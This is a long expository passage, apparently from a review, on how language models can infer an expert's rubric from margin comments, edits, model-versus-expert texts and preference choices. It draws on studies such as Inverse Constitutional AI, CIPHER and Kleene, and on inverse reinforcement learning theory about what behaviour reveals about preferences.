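The first rubric raises the average by 1.76 points, and ten rounds of refinement add another 0.27. Slightly more than half of the 0.27 comes from keeping each score together with the criteria behind it, since the average reached only 4.78 when the revising model received the same information as separate lists.

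How much refinement helps also seems to depend on the model. The researchers repeated the chemistry, education and health tasks with DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4 writing the comments. A learned rubric still helped both models a lot, which is good evidence that the main result isn't just due to a Gemini judge favouring Gemini's comments. But refining the rubric added less than 0.1 points to the average for either model, compared with 0.4 for Gemini on the same three tasks. A department with little time could reasonably stop after the first rubric.

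An alternative to a rubric is to look up what the reviewer said about similar passages. Nagata (2019), in *Toward a Task of Feedback Comment Generation for Writing Learning*, tried this on English learners' preposition mistakes. The system converts each past comment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It finds the word that needs a comment, maps the word's context to the same kind of vector, and returns the nearest past comment. If the mistake concerns "at" but the retrieved comment is about "in", the system discards the comment. Its F1 score was between 0.34 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of needed comments that a system produces with the share of its comments that are right.

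Retrieval suits prepositions much better than a mixed collection of tasks, because learners repeat the same preposition mistakes. When Yoshida and colleagues copied the most similar past comment, the average score was 1.58, well below the score with no help. Giving the model three similar comments to learn from worked better, at 3.97, but made almost no difference on the thesis proposals.

This may be partly because the search compares the new passage with the text of old comments, and a comment like "Citation needed!" has nothing in common with a sentence about surgeons. Comparing the new passage with old passages would have been a stronger baseline. Some of the rubrics' lead over retrieval may also come from showing the model more comments, rather than from the rules. The five-item proposal rubric quotes 11 of the reviewer's comments, and the nine-item one quotes 20.

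### Does a better rubric mean better drafts?

Six of the tasks have a reference rubric, so the researchers could compare the learned rubric with it directly. A model judge scored the learned rubric from 0 to 10 on recall (how much of the reference rubric it covers) and precision (how far it avoids adding other concerns). Refinement raised average recall from 8.07 to 9.24 and lowered average precision from 7.99 to 7.80. Health and materials account for about four fifths of the gain in recall. In the other four fields, the first rubric already scored about 9 or higher on recall.

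In biology, the refined rubric scored a perfect 10 for both recall and precision, but a model using it scored only 2.75 for predicting comments. Having all the right criteria evidently wasn't enough for the model to predict which one a given passage would prompt, or exactly what the comment would say. A low prediction score therefore doesn't prove that a rubric is wrong or incomplete.

The researchers also had a model revise deliberately weak drafts three times and counted how many more items of the reference rubric each draft met afterward. The average gain was 3.41 items without a rubric, 4.03 with the first rubric and 4.30 with the refined one. Most of the improvement came from having a capable model revise the drafts, and using the refined rubric added a little under one item.

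In education, the refined rubric brought no benefit, with a gain of 0.78 items against 0.84 without it. In cybersecurity, the gain was 2.08 with the rubric and 1.98 without it, even though the rubric had improved comment prediction the most in that field, from 1.18 to 7.43. Predicting a reviewer's comments is a different skill from fixing the draft, so a department that wants better proposals would need to measure the quality of the proposals.

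### Comments that came from a rubric

People wrote the comments on the thesis proposals and the learners' essays. For the other seven tasks, language models wrote the comments from existing rubrics. In medical chat, the researchers took criteria from HealthBench, a set of rubrics for medical answers, and had a model write answers that met half the criteria and broke the other half. A model then commented on the criteria each answer broke. For the remaining six tasks, Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the drafts and the comments, using rubrics from *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long professional writing tasks. Experts in each field helped develop most of these rubrics, but the benchmark's creators wrote the one for a medical diagnosis task themselves.

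In these seven tasks, the method recovers a rubric that someone had already written. This is a sensible first test, because a method that failed it would be unlikely to succeed on real comments. But the test can't show that a reviewer's unwritten standards take the form of a list. Polanyi's radiologist may be reacting to a combination of clues that no set of separate criteria would reproduce, and comments generated from a checklist would never reveal this.

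Scores were higher with the refined rubric than with no rubric, by an average of 2.4 points on the synthetic comments and 0.6 on the natural ones. Cybersecurity alone accounts for about a third of the total improvement across the nine tasks.

Simulated people can also be easier to learn from than real ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), participants edited summaries for audiences such as children, while a system tried to learn their preferences from the edits. When GPT-4o, an older model, played the participants, two learning methods needed only a single edit to beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 real people, only one of the methods brought a significant improvement over ten summaries, and the eight people who used it appeared simply to cut sentences, perhaps because they were tired. Real participants'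 summaries for children were little more than half as long as the simulated ones and had a more varied vocabulary. A model that writes comments from a rubric presumably doesn't get tired, or point out a missing source on page one and overlook another on page three, as a human expert might.

The essay comments are natural, but they test knowledge of grammar rules more than tacit standards. For *Shared Task on Feedback Comment Generation for Language Learners* (2021), Nagata, Hagiwara and colleagues had English speakers with teaching experience explain every preposition error in a collection of essays. A typical comment explains that "agree" needs a preposition before its object. Any grammar book contains this rule, and language models are trained on many grammar books, which probably explains why the model scored 7.98 without a rubric. The gain to 8.71 with a rubric is larger than the variation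 between runs. It may reflect how the annotators liked to phrase an explanation, but we can learn little from it about tacit standards.

The thesis proposals are therefore the only real test, and the result is weak. The score rose from 3.00 to 3.42, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 0.57 among runs without a rubric. That standard deviation doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on only three proposals by three students, all with comments from one reviewer. Another reviewer's comments might have produced a different rubric.

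In a published example of a score of 3, a student had listed heavy computing needs as a limitation of a cancer research project. The reviewer objected that the project would need those resources to train its model but not to use it, and asked whether that was an advantage. The AI-generated comment only called it relevant to acknowledge the constraint, perhaps because the refined rubric had come to favor well-described limitations. The reviewer's point came from knowing how such systems work, and no general criterion would have supplied it. A rubric can't fully predict comments like this, however well it captures the reviewer's standards.

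Some of the failures may also come from the data. In the published rubric, the passage attached to the comment "Why 50?" reads "hts. The practical realization o". It starts and ends mid-word and doesn't mention the number 50, so the highlighting has probably shifted. The model is given the whole proposal but has to infer what the comment refers to. Cleaner and more numerous passages would make the test fairer. The second release of *Exposía* now provides material for this, adding 171 proposals and 4,773 inline comments.

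### Knowing where to comment

Yoshida and colleagues always tell the model which passage to comment on, which they acknowledge as a limitation, along with the synthetic comments and the model judge. Specifying the passage makes scoring easier, since each prediction can be compared with one real comment. But it also removes a large part of the reviewer's work, deciding which passages need a comment. Every passage the model sees has received one, so training doesn't teach it when to stay silent, although a reviewer's silence is hard to interpret.

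*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this missing part is. It collects 564 student drafts with instructors' comments from university writing courses and compares those comments with language models' comments on the same drafts. None of the 74 set-ups tested reached an F1 above 0.4. The models struggled to find the points instructors would emphasise, and they did worse the more comments they made. If new staff relied on such a model, the supervisor's few important objections would probably be hard to pick out among many reasonable but less important ones.

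The same paper reports better results for using a model to judge how similar two feedback points are. Two people rated the similarity of 120 pairs, and their ratings correlated at 0.76. Ratings by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correlated at 0.81 with the average of the two people's ratings. Averaging removes some of each person's noise, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that the model was better than the people. Yoshida and colleagues used a different model, scale and instructions, and they didn't check their model's judgments against human ratings. Still, current models appear to compare two comments on the same passage tolerably well.

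### Does the rule add anything to the comments?

A learned rubric is shorter and tidier than the full set of comments, but a model may not need the shorter version. The 118 training comments and their passages total roughly 25,000 characters, which fits easily in a current model's prompt. Yoshida and colleagues compare their rubrics with three retrieved comments, but not with the full set.

Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) come closer to this comparison in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, a study of Kleene, a system they run at a Japanese property technology company. Kleene turns programmers' comments on each other's code into rules, which a language model then applies to new code.

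Before it writes a rule, Kleene checks whether the model needs one. The model reviews the original code without seeing the human comment, and the system is designed to drop the comment if the model makes the same point in any of up to three attempts. The model failed to reproduce 627 of 974 comments, so it would have made more than a third of them without a rule. This filter would be useful in Feedback-to-Rubrics too. It would probably remove most of the preposition comments, and would leave the supervisor's department with a shorter list of points the model misses on its own.

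Asada and colleagues then gave a model ten pieces of code that each contained a problem covered by a rule. The model fully described 3 of the problems without help, 8 when given the original comment thread, and 10 when given the extracted rule. The difference between the thread and the rule is too small to be reliable with so few cases, and the researchers knew the rules when they designed the test. In one case, the thread was a single sentence asking a colleague to write out the word "opportunity". From that comment alone, without a written rule, the model objected to the abbreviations "bk" and "phone_num" in other code.

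The rules may handle exceptions better than the comment threads do. In five test cases, the rule's own exception applied, so the model should have left the code alone. It demanded a change in four of them when it had the thread and in two when it had the rule. But in Kleene, it is mostly the language model that decides where the exceptions belong. The researchers traced 56 clauses from 12 rules back to the original comments. Only 2 clauses stated what a reviewer had said, 38 added conditions or steps, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find.

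Such additions can be useful. One reviewer suggested setting a maximum and minimum number of items in a list. The model's rule added the reason that costs grow with every item if there is no upper limit. Two months later, the system used this reason to flag a notification inside a loop, and the record shows that the code was then fixed. The reviewer had never mentioned costs or loops, so they may have had this reason in mind, or the model may have added a standard of its own.

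Over 65 days, 94 of the 464 rules that had a chance to apply led to a recorded change in the code, and 205 never came up. The records don't show whether those 205 were bad rules or whether the right situation never arose, so counting how often a model cites a criterion is a poor way to decide whether to keep it.

Nine criteria take only a few minutes to read, so the supervisor can check them directly rather than rely on a count. If each clause appears next to the comments that support it, the supervisor can focus on the clauses without comments and delete any of those they don't recognise as their own.

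## How are criteria learned from finished texts, edits and choices?

Many experts leave no margin comments identifying problems, only their own finished work, their corrections to other people's drafts, and records of which version they picked. Their criteria aren't written down in any of these, so a language model has to infer them by comparing two texts and working out what makes one better. The methods differ mostly in where the second text comes from.

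### An expert's text against a model's

The supervisor's department may have a collection of excellent proposals but no drafts or comments. Li and colleagues at Meta turn such texts into comparisons. They remove a section from a computer science paper and have a model write its own version of about the same length.

Ordinary model judges were poor at telling whether the expert's section or the model's was better. The researchers used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges, and the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When the judges used rubrics written by a model, the model's section scored higher every time. Those rubrics gave points for the paper's main claims, methods and results, so a model could score well by summarizing the whole paper in its introduction. The human authors lost points because they had deliberately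 left most of that out.

The researchers therefore revise the meta-prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to write a rubric for a given section. One round works as follows:

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and writes four to six weighted criteria for that section.
2. A judge scores the expert's section and the model's section from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program computes the weighted averages and lowers the score of any text that is much too long or too short.
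3. A third model, the optimiser, receives the average gap between the two scores and a list of examples that starts with the worst failures. For each one it sees the names and weights of the criteria and the judge's short reasons, but not the texts themselves.
4. The optimiser rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap in the expert's favour.

Li and colleagues ran seven rounds on eight papers and measured the gap (expert score minus model score) on five others. The gap rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. Over the run, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three quarters of the change therefore came from the model's lower scores, and the experts still earned only half of the available points. The rubrics seem to describe the flaws in model writing better than the strengths of expert writing.

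The best meta-prompt gives 35–40% of the weight to whether a section includes only what belongs in it. For example, a related-work section must not mention the paper's own method, and an abstract must not list datasets. One detail that doesn't belong caps the score for that criterion at 5. The instructions also include the line "Omission Is a Virtue", the kind of standard that experienced writers follow but rarely think to explain.

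### Expert, or merely human?

In each of these pairs, a human expert wrote one text and a model wrote the other. A criterion that detects the habits of language models will therefore widen the gap as well as one that detects expertise. The researchers told the optimiser to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". But the optimiser produced a meta-prompt for rubrics that separate "genuinely excellent human writing from competent model completions", which again mixes quality with signs of who wrote the text.

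*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) names its four datasets in the abstract, as many computer science papers do. The learned meta-prompt has a rule against listing datasets, which would limit this abstract to 5 out of 10 on the most heavily weighted criterion. Perhaps the best writers avoid such lists, or perhaps models overuse them and the optimiser applied a useful warning for models to all writers.

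It also matters who counts as an expert. For the papers, the researchers had a language model, Muse Spark 1.1, rate the writing in 400 papers and took the 13 with the highest ratings. They had firmer grounds in two other experiments, where they used novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as good or featured.

Li and colleagues tested whether the paper rubrics measure quality by comparing human sections with GPT-5.6's. The human sections scored higher by an average of 1.39 for well-written papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for poor ones. These gaps should have been about equal if the rubrics detected only human authorship, so the rubrics evidently capture some of what a model rates as good writing. The gap for poor papers is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 may write these sections worse than a poor human writer does, or the rubrics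 may give some credit for sounding human. Pairs in which people wrote both texts would help settle this, and the supervisor's department could use students' first drafts and their revised versions.

### Training a writer on the rubrics

Li and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, as a writer. They learned new rubrics against the trained writer to find its remaining faults, and trained it again. In principle, this loop continues until the optimiser can no longer find a gap.

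On a scale where the human original scores 10, the writer reached 11.0 on the first set of rubrics after one round of training, but dropped from 10.4 to 7.0 on the second set, which it hadn't trained on. This drop is why the researchers repeat the training. Training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4. On a third set, kept for testing, the final writer scored 9.6, up from 8.4 before any training.

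In blind comparisons, the researchers themselves preferred the trained writer's paper sections to those of the same model before training by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These are good results for the training, but they don't show that the writer matches an expert. On Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers think this was partly because the judge was too weak to guide the training.

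The judge also overlooked sentence length in the stories, which suggests that some properties of expert writing are easier to count than to judge. The human authors' sentences averaged 17 words and the untrained model's averaged 13. Training raised the model's rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, but its sentences grew to an average of 27 words. When the researchers added a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed the same.

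### Principles that reproduce recorded choices

Findeis and colleagues worked out an early method for turning recorded choices into criteria. The name of their method refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge answers. Inverse constitutional AI starts from the judgements and looks for the constitution:

c* = arg max agreement(pₒ, p(c)), with at most n principles in c

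Here pₒ stands for the recorded choices and p(c) for the choices a model makes when it follows constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

A model asked why someone preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma might propose three principles: select the more current answer, select the longer one, and select the more cautious one. The algorithm collects these proposals from many pairs, groups those with nearly the same meaning, and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether the principle favours the first answer, the second or neither. The constitution consists of the principles with the most correct votes after subtracting the wrong ones.

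Findeis and colleagues used this voting step to look for biases in 7,490 choices from PRISM, the collection that contains the Ramaphosa pair. A principle favouring overly long answers applied to 97% of the pairs and matched people's choices in 57.7% of those. One favouring neutrality over information applied to 46% and matched 58.0%. Both rates are slightly above the 50% expected by chance. In another collection, Chatbot Arena, the neutrality principle matched only 40.8%, so people there leaned the other way. These results don't show why a particular person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and the researchers stress that a principle can correlate with choices even if nobody followed it.

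Ranking principles by net score, the number of pairs they get right minus the number they get wrong, can also hide how reliable they are. Out of 100 pairs, a principle that is right on 60 and wrong on 40 scores 20. A principle that applies to only 30 pairs and is right on 25 of them gets the same score, although it is much more reliable when it applies. By default, the algorithm also drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, to avoid rules that fit only a few cases. If one proposal in thirty has a serious ethical problem, the criterion that catches it could be dropped, even if it is the supervisor's most important one.

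The method works best where people's choices differ from the model's. Findeis and colleagues took 65 pairs, reversed everyone's choices, and learned a constitution from the result. On 65 new pairs, also reversed, GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed ones 66% of the time with the constitution and 27% without it. With the original choices, the constitution brought no improvement, because GPT-4o already made mostly the same ones. A department that learns a rubric from the supervisor's choices might likewise see no gain in accuracy if the model already makes mostly the same choices, though the rubric could still be worth reading.

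### Checking each explanation on its own pair

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe Auto-Rubric, which tests criteria earlier. A model proposes criteria that explain one choice, and a judge applies them to the same pair of answers. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The researchers say that inverse constitutional AI often lacks verification, which seems unfair given its voting step. The more important difference is that Auto-Rubric revises criteria that fail, whereas inverse constitutional AI discards them.

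This produces a large pile of overlapping criteria. To select a compact core set, the researchers turn each criterion into a vector and look for the set with the highest coding rate, a measure of how widely the vectors spread:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

The columns of E are the criteria's vectors, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance. Suppose that ε is 1, every vector has length 1, and the set contains a single criterion about citing sources. The determinant is then 2. Adding an exact copy leaves it at 2. Adding instead a criterion with an unrelated meaning, whose vector is perpendicular to the first, raises it to 2.25. The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever criterion increases C the most and stops when the increase becomes too small. In the main experiment, the process settled after 70 preference pairs, with about 60 criteria that a model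 then sorted under five headings.

The coding rate measures how different the criteria are from one another, but not how often they are right or how much they matter. A peculiar criterion that explains one odd choice is therefore more likely to be selected, because it differs so much from the others. Xie and colleagues propose measuring how often each criterion in the final set is right on new pairs, and how much accuracy drops without it. A department using the method would want to use these measurements to prune the list.

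### A new rubric for every request

The methods described so far for learning from choices produce one list of criteria for a whole collection. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues instead train a model to write a new rubric for each request. To create the training examples, they show a language model a request with a preferred and a rejected answer. In one case, the request was to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer was "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you".

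The model extracts two kinds of criteria. Hard rules come from the request itself, which in this example is to make the sentence negative. Principles are qualities that aren't in the request, such as preserving the rest of the meaning. Both answers are negative, so the hard rule can't distinguish them, and the model has to compare the answers to find the principle. The same model then judges the pair using the new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the wrong answer.

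This filter removes mistakes in the data, but it also removes cases in which people had a good reason that the model failed to find. A department would learn the most from those cases. Much of the data also doesn't record human choices. For the science and medical questions, reward models ranked answers written by other language models, so the rubrics are partly one model's description of another model's rankings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the models and datasets.

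Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, stay closer to human judgement. They collected 5,651 research questions, each with two long AI-written reports, and had at least three people with a master's degree or higher choose the better report. A model reads only the question and writes a rubric, with 13.3 items on average. The rubric for a report on common network failures gave 5 points for covering several types of failure and deducted 2 for wrong technical explanations.

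The researchers train this model by trial and error. It writes eight rubrics for a question, and a judge uses each one to score both reports. A rubric gets +1 if the report people preferred scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. Another model rates the rubric's design, which can add up to 4 points, and the rubric loses a point if its format is wrong. Training makes the model more likely to write rubrics that get more points.

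The human choices mattered more than the other model's opinion, even though that opinion was worth up to 4 points and could easily have outweighed them. On new questions, rubrics trained only on the human choices picked the preferred report 64.8% of the time, compared with 61.5% for rubrics trained only on the model's opinion. Training on both gave 65.7%, which is about five more correct pairs than human choices alone in a test set of roughly 565. A general rubric written by people scored 48.8%, no better than guessing.

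Any two annotators agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, and Lv and colleagues treat this figure as a practical ceiling. The real ceiling is probably higher, because the rubrics have to predict the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than a single person's.

### What an edit adds to a choice

Suppose a proposal reads "We will interview 50 healthcare professionals and 50 education professionals", and the supervisor changes it to "I will interview eight nurses". The edit shows which sentence was wrong and what the supervisor would accept instead. A choice between two whole proposals would show only which one the supervisor preferred. Editing also means the supervisor doesn't have to choose between versions someone else offered, both of which might be bad.

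Even so, this edit changes the number of people, the profession and the pronoun without explanation. The supervisor may want a smaller study, participants a student can reach, or the pronoun "I" because the student works alone. More edits to other proposals could narrow down the possible reasons.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, automate this kind of inference for a writing assistant. In their method, CIPHER, the assistant writes a summary or an email, and the user corrects it. If the corrections exceed a set amount, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores this description with a vector representing the document. For a new document, it looks up the descriptions from the most similar past documents, merges them, and has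 the assistant follow the result.

If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the preference the assistant just followed, so it treats minimal editing as approval. This is reasonable when the user is about to send the email under their own name, but riskier when the user is a tired supervisor who may leave faults uncorrected.

GPT-4 played the user in the main experiments, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Its summaries still needed about five times as much editing as those of an assistant that knew the hidden preferences. CIPHER also took a long time to learn some preferences. The simulated user wanted film reviews summarised as questions and answers, but a description from round 12 included only a clear and concise style.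 One from round 123 included the question-and-answer format.

GPT-4 edited only to satisfy the hidden preference, but real editors also make other changes. The clinicians in Jeong and colleagues' study, for example, often added facts that the AI system had never seen. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit some of the summaries, but told them which preference to apply. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether CIPHER can discover standards that people haven't put into words.

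### Location, direction, reason and priority

To write a useful criterion, a model needs information about where the problem is, what would be better, why, and how much the problem matters compared with others. The four kinds of evidence differ in how much of this information they provide.

| Evidence | Location | Direction | Reason | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline comment | The marked passage | Sometimes | Often, in a few words | Rarely |
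| Finished text | None | Only by comparison with a weaker text | None | Hints, from what the expert left out |
| Choice | None | Which version is better, but not which feature | None, unless someone asks | Yes, over many choices in which criteria conflict |
| Edit | The changed words | An acceptable replacement | None | Hints, from what the expert bothered to change |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Lv and colleagues required their annotators to write one to three sentences on the main reason for each choice, but used these explanations only to check the quality of the work, not for training. The supervisor's folder is full of reasons, but they may not show how much each fault matters. The rubric that Yoshida and colleagues learned from such comments deducts one point for every fault. The department could show the supervisor pairs of old proposals, one with a narrow question and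 poor sources and the other with a broad question and good sources, and ask which is better. A few dozen of these choices would probably reveal more about the weights than another thousand comments.

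## What does an expert's behaviour reveal, and what does it leave open?

Suppose the supervisor has marked twenty passages with a red line and no explanation. All twenty have an informal tone and make a claim without a source. Every unmarked passage has a neutral tone and cites its sources. At least four rules fit this record perfectly, and they differ only on passages that aren't in the folder.

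| Passage | Flag if unsourced | Flag if informal | Flag only if both | Flag if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced and informal (in the folder) | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Sourced and neutral (in the folder) | – | – | – | – |
| Informal but sourced (not in the folder) | – | Flag | – | Flag |
| Unsourced but neutral (not in the folder) | Flag | – | – | Flag |

If a student writes next year that surgeons "go crazy for" augmented-reality headsets and cites a survey that supports the claim, two of the rules would flag the sentence and two would not.

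Held-out prediction can't separate the rules if the held-out proposals resemble the rest, because students who forget their sources also tend to write informally. Suppose one faulty passage in fifty has only one of the two faults. A test on twenty faulty passages would then include no such passage about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Even if it included one, the rules would differ on only one prediction in twenty, and a single careless judgement by the supervisor could hide the difference.

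A minimal pair, two versions of a passage that differ in one feature, works much better. The department takes one of the twenty passages, adds a proper source without changing the wording, and asks whether the supervisor would still mark it. Then it removes the source, makes the tone neutral, and asks again. Together, the two answers single out one of the four rules.

The number of rival rules grows quickly with the number of features. Two features make four kinds of passage. The folder covers two of these, and the supervisor might or might not mark each of the others, which gives 2² = 4 rules. Three features that always occur together leave six unseen kinds and 2⁶ = 64 rules. Ten leave 1,022 unseen kinds, far too many to ask about. But if each feature either earns a mark on its own or never matters, ten questions are enough, each about a passage with only one of the features. Rubrics that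 add up separate criteria rely on much the same assumption, which would be wrong for a supervisor who tolerates a casual tone or a missing source but not both together.

### Many goals for one behaviour

AI researchers call a more general version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and looks for a policy (a way of choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's policy and looks for the reward function.

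Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which reward functions fit an expert who always acts optimally. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their result for a finite number of situations. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each situation. P₁ contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another when the expert acts as usual, and Pₐ contains the corresponding probabilities for action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the expert can expect from each situation onward. The condition therefore holds when departing once from the expert's policy never raises the expected total reward.

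A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, since an expert who wants nothing has no reason to act differently. So does any solution multiplied by a positive number. Many quite different rewards can also satisfy it, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. To choose among them, they suggested picking the reward that puts the expert's action furthest ahead of the next best one, while keeping rewards small and mostly zero. This produces a single answer, but the expert's behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one. For example, the method could represent a supervisor's many mild standards as a few strong ones.

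Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every weight in a rubric leaves the ranking of proposals unchanged. More evidence can remove some of the rest. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, if an expert's choices are random in a particular way, observing the same expert in sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward up to a constant. Minimal pairs apply the same idea on a small scale by creating situations in which rival standards lead to different choices.

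Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the department wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants to imitate an expert doesn't need to know the expert's true preferences. Any of the four rules would work for proposals like the old ones. But rewards that explain the same behaviour can favour different actions in a new setting, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from this problem in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*. The problem matters here because new staff will need the rubric most when a proposal is unlike anything in the folder.

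### Preferences and mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed an expert who makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

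π = p(R)

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy completely.

The natural reply is that such planners are far-fetched and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Suppose the supervisor writes "Citation needed!" beside every unsourced claim. Four explanations predict exactly the same comments:

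- The supervisor wants sources and asks for them sensibly.
- The supervisor wants nothing and writes the comments out of habit.
- The supervisor wants to write exactly these comments and does so.
- The supervisor wants students to leave out sources and always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They prove that explanations like the habit and the love of writing comments are among the simplest available. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the simplest ones, arguing that it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

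Sometimes an expert's behaviour fits more than one plausible explanation. Suppose a supervisor objects to an informal tone more often when the student's grammar is poor. This could be a bias that the supervisor would be embarrassed to discover, or a considered view that such students should play it safe. Both explanations predict the same comments on every possible proposal, so even a minimal pair can't show which is right. The supervisor is the obvious person to ask whether the pattern belongs in the rubric.

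### What ordinary assumptions restore

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Language models have presumably learned many of these from human writing. A model that reads "Citation needed!" infers that the reviewer wants a citation, and is nearly always right. The theorem is therefore little obstacle to learning ordinary criteria. The risk is greater with an unusual supervisor, because the model may interpret their comments as if a typical supervisor had written them.

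The usual mathematical assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. A person chooses better options more often but sometimes slips:

P(a) = e^(βr(a)) / Σ e^(βr(b))

The sum covers all the available options b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to train reward models. Under this assumption, if the supervisor always chooses a narrow proposal with poor sources over a broad one with good sources, we learn only that the first is better. If the supervisor chooses it only most of the time, the frequency also indicates how much better it is. Even so, the choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in reward, so a careful supervisor with weak preferences and an erratic one with strong preferences can choose alike.

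*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference assuming perfect choices is not robust to any deviation from that assumption, while inference assuming noisy rationality is robust to many kinds. This is a good reason to prefer the noisy model, but some biases still mislead it badly. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that was given a simulated person's bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away, and the robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. Similarly, if the supervisor reads the introduction carefully and skims the rest, a model could infer that introductions matter more than methods.

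### What silence means

Most passages in the folder have no comment. The supervisor may have approved of them, run out of time, or noticed a fault and decided that others were more urgent. For a rubric, approval suggests that no criterion applies, running out of time suggests nothing, and a lower priority suggests a criterion with a small weight.

How much we can learn from silence depends on how often the supervisor comments on faults they mind. Suppose the department thinks it equally likely that the supervisor does or doesn't mind unsourced opening remarks, and three such remarks have gone unmarked. If the supervisor comments on 60% of the faults they mind, the probability that they mind these remarks falls from 50% to 6%. If they comment on only 10%, it falls only to 42%. The calculation treats the three silences as independent, which they aren't if all three come from one proposal that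 the supervisor read on a train, where it was harder to write comments.

The folder doesn't record this comment rate, but other evidence can help, such as the grades in *Exposía*. Full marks for sources and no comment on them suggest approval, while lost marks without a comment suggest that the instructor saw a fault and chose not to mention it. The position of a passage also helps. One near other comments was probably read, but one after the last comment may not have been, and an expert who hasn't read a passage hasn't chosen to leave it alone. Skalse and Abate cite earlier research in which a mistake about the options a person was choosing from could be catastrophic for inferring their preferences.

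Supervisors may also tailor their comments to the student. A supervisor may praise a helpful footnote because the student needs encouragement, or give a struggling student one manageable task and save the other twelve objections for later. "Why 50?" may be meant to make the student think rather than to object to the number. A model that uses these comments as a plain record of the proposal's quality will treat tact or teaching as a standard. Correcting for this would require information about the student, such as whether this was a first draft. The model could also compare the comments with the supervisor's private notes or grades.

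Some of the supervisor's most important standards may not appear in the folder. If no student has ever invented interview data, the supervisor has never had to object to it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this limit precise for an expert who acts with some randomness in a fixed environment. Reward can move between steps without changing which policy is best, and the expert's behaviour is consistent with any reward in situations that never arise. A rubric learned only from the folder could therefore give full marks to a proposal with invented data. The model may fill this gap with its own common sense, which is probably what we want here, but the rubric should then label the criterion as coming from the model.

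Finally, the reason for a comment may lie outside the text. The supervisor might call a topic unsuitable because two other students are already working on it. A model that sees only the proposal may wrongly attribute the comment to something in the text, such as a question that is too broad. A department could catch some of these cases by having the model flag comments that the text doesn't seem to explain, instead of inferring a criterion from every comment.

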